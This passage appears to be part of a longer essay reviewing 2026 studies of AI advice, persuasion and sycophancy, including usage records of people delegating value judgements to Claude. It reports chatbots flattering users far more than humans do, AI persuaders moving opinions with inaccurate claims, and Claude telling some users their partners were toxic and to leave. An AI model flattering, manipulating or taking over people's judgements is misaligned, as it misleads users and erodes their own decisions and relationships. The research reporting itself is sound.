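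People can also trust an adviser more without being more influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The 572 participants included those who acted as human advisers.

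People found the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice more convincing. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the experiment wasn't large enough to rule out that talking to the AI reduced donations by about £10.

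The AI's recommendation changed with the conversation. When the researchers asked the model how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised people, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their point of view. A good adviser should sometimes do this, since a person who needs the money has a reason to keep more of it. But if the teacher asked such a system whether the cello was worthwhile, its answer might depend on how keen she already sounded.

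### What flattery does to a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did when answering the same kinds of question. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people expect an argument. In their own experiment, however, 87 per cent of the AI advisers approved of the person's actions, compared with 47 per cent of the human advisers. So AI seems to flatter people more than other people do, even if the Reddit answers exaggerate the difference.

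Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. But they trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

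In another experiment, people read identical replies that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a person. They trusted a reply less and thought it was lower in quality if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Maier and colleagues' participants instead trusted the AI more, perhaps because it wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers. In both experiments, the adviser people trusted more had no greater effect on their decisions. So asking the teacher whether she trusts her machine would be a poor way to find out how much it influences her.

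Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so flattery may have made people stubborn, criticism may have made them sorry, or both. They had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts with other people. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism, although blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

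Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group had no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood by it and more inclined to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This seems to be partly because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. They didn't spend any less time with other people.

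The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the trial tested several other outcomes, so someone should repeat it before anyone relies on the result. The trial still shows that people can enjoy advice and intend to follow it while their social satisfaction gets slightly worse.

Being able to compare advisers may not lead people to choose a more honest one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the one that agreed with them. They tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The teacher could reasonably want either, but only the challenging one would be likely to tell her that she was about to give up the cello for a bad reason.

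### An AI that is trying to persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told AI systems to persuade people of a particular view, an instruction the chatbots in the personal advice trials had not been given. They compared the AI systems with skilled people who had the same task. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in text conversations, most of them about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after each policy conversation, and the researchers compared the change with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

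| Who tried to persuade them | Extra agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it.

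The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when someone had given them false information.

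In the last experiment, the AI also got people to give away real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, talking with an AI didn't increase donations. Maier and colleagues told their model to advise people, while Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to get donations. The experiments also used different charities, models and sums of money. If the instructions explain the difference in results, a chatbot's effect on what the teacher does will depend a great deal on whether somebody has told it what to get her to do.

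Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People who had talked about Save the Children were no more generous than others when given another chance to donate about four and a half months later. Unlike a persuader with one chance, a machine that talked to the teacher every morning could repeat itself, but nobody has yet measured how well that would work over several years.

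### From chatbots to a superintelligence

We learn more from these experiments about people than about what a superintelligence would know. People have already acted on advice from chatbots, including advice that contradicted itself. They would probably be at least as willing to act on advice from a more articulate system with a better record. Any later system could also easily persuade people by making many claims quickly.

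Even the evidence about people is limited. Most of those who asked GPT-4o for help already knew that they wanted better health, a better job or an easier marriage, so it mainly advised them on how to achieve those goals. The experiments on moral advice come closer to letting a machine make value choices, but each concerned a single decision. None of the researchers had a machine tell people what to spend the next ten years on. People might resist such advice because the choice matters so much, or follow it because they don't know how to decide for themselves.

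The lack of any gain in well-being from following GPT-4o's advice is very weak evidence about a superintelligence's advice. Nobody could have used a poor chess program from 1975 to work out how strong engines would become. A system that knew far more than GPT-4o might find advice that made people's lives much better. People followed GPT-4o's advice, but that doesn't show they would be wise to follow its successors, because people also followed a chatbot that gave inconsistent answers.

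The results on flattery are harder to extrapolate to a superintelligence because they concern faithfulness. Developers could train a superintelligence to be more candid than today's chatbots. But if they kept training it to win people's approval, it might flatter people too skilfully for them to notice.

### A ten-year test of advice on what is worthwhile

A proper test would need participants in something like the teacher's position, such as people who have just retired on a good pension and want help deciding what to do. Researchers could randomly assign them to five groups:

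- The machine interviews them at length, recommends one pursuit and explains why it would be worthwhile for them.
- The machine interviews them too, but recommends the pursuit it chose for another participant of similar age and health, and makes the best honest case for it.
- The machine predicts what each option would be like and asks questions, but never says which is worthwhile.
- A person with relevant experience advises them for the same number of hours.
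- They get no adviser.

The second group is the most important comparison. If its members did as well as those in the first group, the benefit would have come from being encouraged to do something, and the machine's judgement about each person would have added nothing. Everyone would have to agree beforehand that they might get a recommendation the machine had chosen for someone else, and be free to ignore it or leave.

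Researchers could find out in two or three weeks whether the teacher had bought a cello, but they would have to follow people for about as long as the advice was meant to last, which in her case is ten years, to find out whether it was good. They could interview everyone after one, two, five and ten years. The machine would stop advising anyone after the second year, so that the researchers could see who carried on without it.

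The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,568 people. If a third of them dropped out over ten years, each group would have to start with about 2,350, or nearly 12,000 across five groups. A trial designed to detect only differences of 0.2 or more would need about 3,000 in total.

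Benefit is the hardest thing to measure, because the machine might have changed what people want. Before the first interview, each participant should write down what would make the next ten years a success or a failure. At the end, she would score her life by that standard and by the one she held by then, and the researchers would report the two scores separately. They would also ask her family and friends how she was doing. Interviewers who didn't know which group she was in would ask why her pursuit was worthwhile, and whether she would give it up if the machine said it had made a mistake.

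If the first group did better than the second on nearly all of these measures, people would have a good reason to take the machine's recommendations seriously. If people in the first group did better by their new standards but worse by their old ones, the trial couldn't settle which standards should count. Developers would probably also replace the machine several times during the ten years, so the results would describe an adviser that nobody used any more.

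## What people already ask AI to decide, and what they say they want

Nobody has run a ten-year trial like that, but people already ask chatbots what to do with their lives, and chatbot companies keep records. Those records show how people behave when they haven't been recruited for a study. Surveys are less direct, since they mostly ask people about machines or worlds they haven't tried.

### How often people ask what they should do

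Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is based on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier identified about 6 per cent of these as conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, for example with a question beginning "Should I". Of that group, 27 per cent concerned health, 26 per cent careers, 12 per cent relationships and 11 per cent personal finance.

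The chemistry teacher's question about the cello would probably count as personal development. That topic, parenting, law, ethics and spirituality make up the remaining quarter, which is about one conversation in seventy, so questions like hers must be even rarer.

OpenAI's figures look higher. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classed about 29 per cent of messages as practical guidance, but that category includes tutoring and workout plans. Only about 2 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. We therefore can't tell from the two companies' figures whether ChatGPT's users ask for direction more often than Claude's do.

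### Handing over value judgements

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on delegating value choices. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. A small Claude model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for several risks, including what the researchers call value judgement distortion potential, the risk that a machine's values will replace a person's own because she has left a judgement to it. The table gives the researchers' levels, with the rates from Anthropic's summary.

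| Level | What the person does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2 per cent of conversations. The severe cases are rare, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 of them.

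To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude sort the conversations into groups and describe each group, instead of reading them themselves. In one severe group, people asked dozens of times whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude called the partners manipulative or toxic and told people to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. Most of the judgements people sought were about somebody they knew or their own behaviour, and they hardly ever objected to the verdict.

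Another group was closer to the teacher's case. These people asked Claude whether what they were doing about their spending, dating, careers, gaming and self-improvement was all right, and Claude told them what they should do instead. Many adopted its rules as their own standards. The researchers rated this group moderate.

Anthropic stresses that people asked for these judgements and Claude supplied them, so they were "voluntarily ceding" their agency rather than being passively manipulated. Ceding it this way was more common among people in a crisis or major upheaval, which should worry anyone who expects AI to put many people out of work at once.

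The ratings mostly measure how far people delegate, although the word "distortion" suggests harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the risk to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which may turn out well or badly. They also assume that people have to discover their own values. Someone who believes a machine could be an expert on what is worthwhile might say that some of the same conversations contain good advice.

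The researchers looked for signs that people had made judgements at odds with their own values, and found none in the main sample. But they could only have detected this if a person said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed to fit the AI's advice would have had no reason to. They did find regret about actions, in roughly one conversation in 5,600. In a typical case, someone had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then felt that the words weren't really their own.

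### What people liked, and whether they are asking more

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The few in which people seemed to have acted against their values, or made judgements at odds with them, got a lower share than average. People apparently liked being told what to think, but not once they noticed that it had gone wrong.

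The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which stand in for people's approval during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over from the user. They generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick one. The answers it picked took over from the user about as often as answers picked without it. Training with such a model might therefore not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't reliably fix it.

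Flattery was also most common on some of the subjects where people might look for a purpose. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude gave flattering or overly agreeable answers in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to flatter people who had pushed back. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people who asked about relationships about half as often as its predecessor did. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

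Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. But only some people rate their conversations. If better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for them to complain about, personal conversations would make up more of the ratings even if nobody was delegating more. People may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles.

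### The companies hold the evidence

All these figures come from companies describing their own products, and the companies' AI models did the classifying. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ones, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. There were about ten times as many moderate cases as severe ones, so if Claude had wrongly rated just 5 per cent of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up about half of the severe group. The finding that severe cases are rare is therefore more reliable than the exact rate.

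Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. In the spring of 2026 it let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but they saw only totals, and Claude again classified the conversations. A badly worded question could lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and the groups couldn't read the conversations to check.

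### What people tell pollsters

Surveys don't depend on the companies' records. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults about AI for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and a majority wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. About two-thirds thought AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Nearly three-quarters said the same about advising people on their faith in God, which was the survey's closest question to whether a machine should tell people what their lives are for.

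Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 Americans who had used AI before about delegating nine tasks each, drawn from different parts of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than health or work tasks. People who feared that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling were less willing to delegate it. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or had the final say.

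Pollsters have long asked what people would do if they didn't need to earn a living. In a study published in 1955, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked 401 employed American men whether they would go on working if they inherited enough to live comfortably. Eighty per cent said they would, most often to keep themselves occupied. The General Social Survey has asked American workers a similar question since the 1970s, and around 70 per cent have usually said they would continue.

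Their answers fit the behaviour of the Swedish lottery winners, who mostly kept their jobs. But a rich person who keeps working today still does something that others need, and has colleagues who expect her to turn up. Nobody asked these workers whether they would keep working if a machine could do the job better for free. Some of those who wanted to keep busy might be just as happy with an activity outside work, such as singing in a choir.

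Jobs that people find meaningful seem to be more at risk from automation than they used to be. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' ratings of satisfaction and meaning in 417 occupations with two estimates of each job's exposure to automation. In the 2013 estimate, the most exposed jobs tended to be the less satisfying and meaningful ones. In the 2023 estimate, which covers systems like ChatGPT, that link weakens or even reverses. Teachers and therapists are now among those exposed.

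This undermines the hope that machines will take over the drudgery and leave people the work they love. But the two estimates come from different researchers who measured different things, so their methods may explain part of the change. A job can also be exposed to AI without disappearing if AI takes over only some of its tasks.

For *Being Human in 2035*, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts whether growing dependence on AI would change being human for better or worse. The communications professor Andy Opel hoped that separating identity from paid work would leave people freer to care for one another. Jonathan Grudin feared that people would become like drones in an ant colony, while Ray Schroeder expected AI to guide them towards the good of all. In the center's later collection, *Heart & Soul*, Greg Sherwin predicted that people would let AI make crucial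 decisions about their lives, including how they relate to others.

These experts chose to reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to, so they are not a random sample. Their essays are useful for the possibilities they raise, but we would learn little about the future by counting the optimists among them.

### Asking people about the experience machine

Even a perfect random sample of people may give misleading answers about a life that none of them has lived. Philosophers have tested this with Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that provides perfectly convincing pleasures. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers asked students a version of Nozick's question about whether they would plug in, and 84 per cent said they would not.

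Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine being told that, because of a mistake, they had been in such a machine all along. They could stay connected and forget being told, or go back to their real lives. If people mainly wanted contact with reality, most of the students should have chosen to leave.

| What he told them about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
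|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security jail | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result isn't surprising, since someone can value reality and still not want to live in a cell. But half of those offered a real life in Monaco, which most people would envy, also turned it down. De Brigard explains this by saying that people prefer the life they already have, which in his version is the one inside the machine. The same preference counts against the machine in Nozick's version, where people start outside it.

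People who prefer to stay where they are may also have a good reason rather than a bias. A woman might refuse to plug in, for example, because her husband would be left outside. Weijers tried to remove such attachments by asking students about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. When they had to say which would be better for him from then on, a small majority chose the machine.

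None of this shows that people should plug in. Students advising a stranger may think mostly about his comfort, because they don't know what else he cares about. But the proportion who choose reality changes so much with the wording that the 84 per cent can't be a simple measure of how much people value reality.

The same problem affects any survey about total automation. Suppose a pollster asks the teacher, while she still has her job, whether she would like to live in a world where nobody needs her. She would have to give up her pupils, and she can picture that loss much more clearly than any gain. Her granddaughter, who has grown up in that world, might be just as horrified if asked whether she would move to one where people must work because others would go hungry or untaught if they didn't. If 80 per cent of each generation preferred its own world, the surveys would show that people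 get attached to the lives they know, but not which world was better.

Pollsters could ask the question both ways, and ask some people to choose for a stranger. If most people still rejected total automation in every version, their answers would be much stronger evidence. It would also help to ask why they reject it. Someone who doubts that the machines would share their wealth might change her mind if she trusted them to, while someone who says she wants other people to need her is objecting to total automation itself.

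### What people say and what they do

People's behaviour sometimes seems to contradict what they tell researchers. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were reluctant to hand over matters of health and work, but these are the two subjects on which people most often ask Claude for guidance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were unwilling to let machines make moral decisions that affect others. Yet according to Anthropic, the Stanford group in its pilot found that over half of conversations involved handing over work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

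Much of the contradiction is only apparent. A woman can ask a chatbot about her blood pressure without letting it change her medication. Drafting a contract is consequential, but it needn't involve a moral choice. The Stanford group also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude gave them. That is close to what Wheeler and colleagues' respondents said they wanted.

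The clearer mismatch is in communication. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were relatively happy to hand communication over to AI, which may be reasonable for a message to a landlord. But the regrets that Sharma and colleagues found were often about messages to partners and family, which people had sent more or less as Claude wrote them. A survey that groups both kinds of message together could miss this difference, and people may not notice it until after they have sent the message.

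The surveys and the records also cover different people. The Americans who told Pew that AI should play no role in love may not be the ones who ask Claude about their marriages. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that most research measures what people intend or report, not how much they actually rely on AI for important decisions. Researchers could ask volunteers what they would never let a machine decide, then, with permission, study a year of their conversations with AI.

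The teacher might sincerely say that she would never let a machine choose what she lives for. But on Monday she asks it whether to practise or rest, on Tuesday whether her sister's criticism was fair, and on Wednesday whether the quartet is still worth the trouble. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they might have rated all three as mild, even if the machine had decided almost everything she did by the end of the year. They would need to look at the whole year of conversations together to see that.
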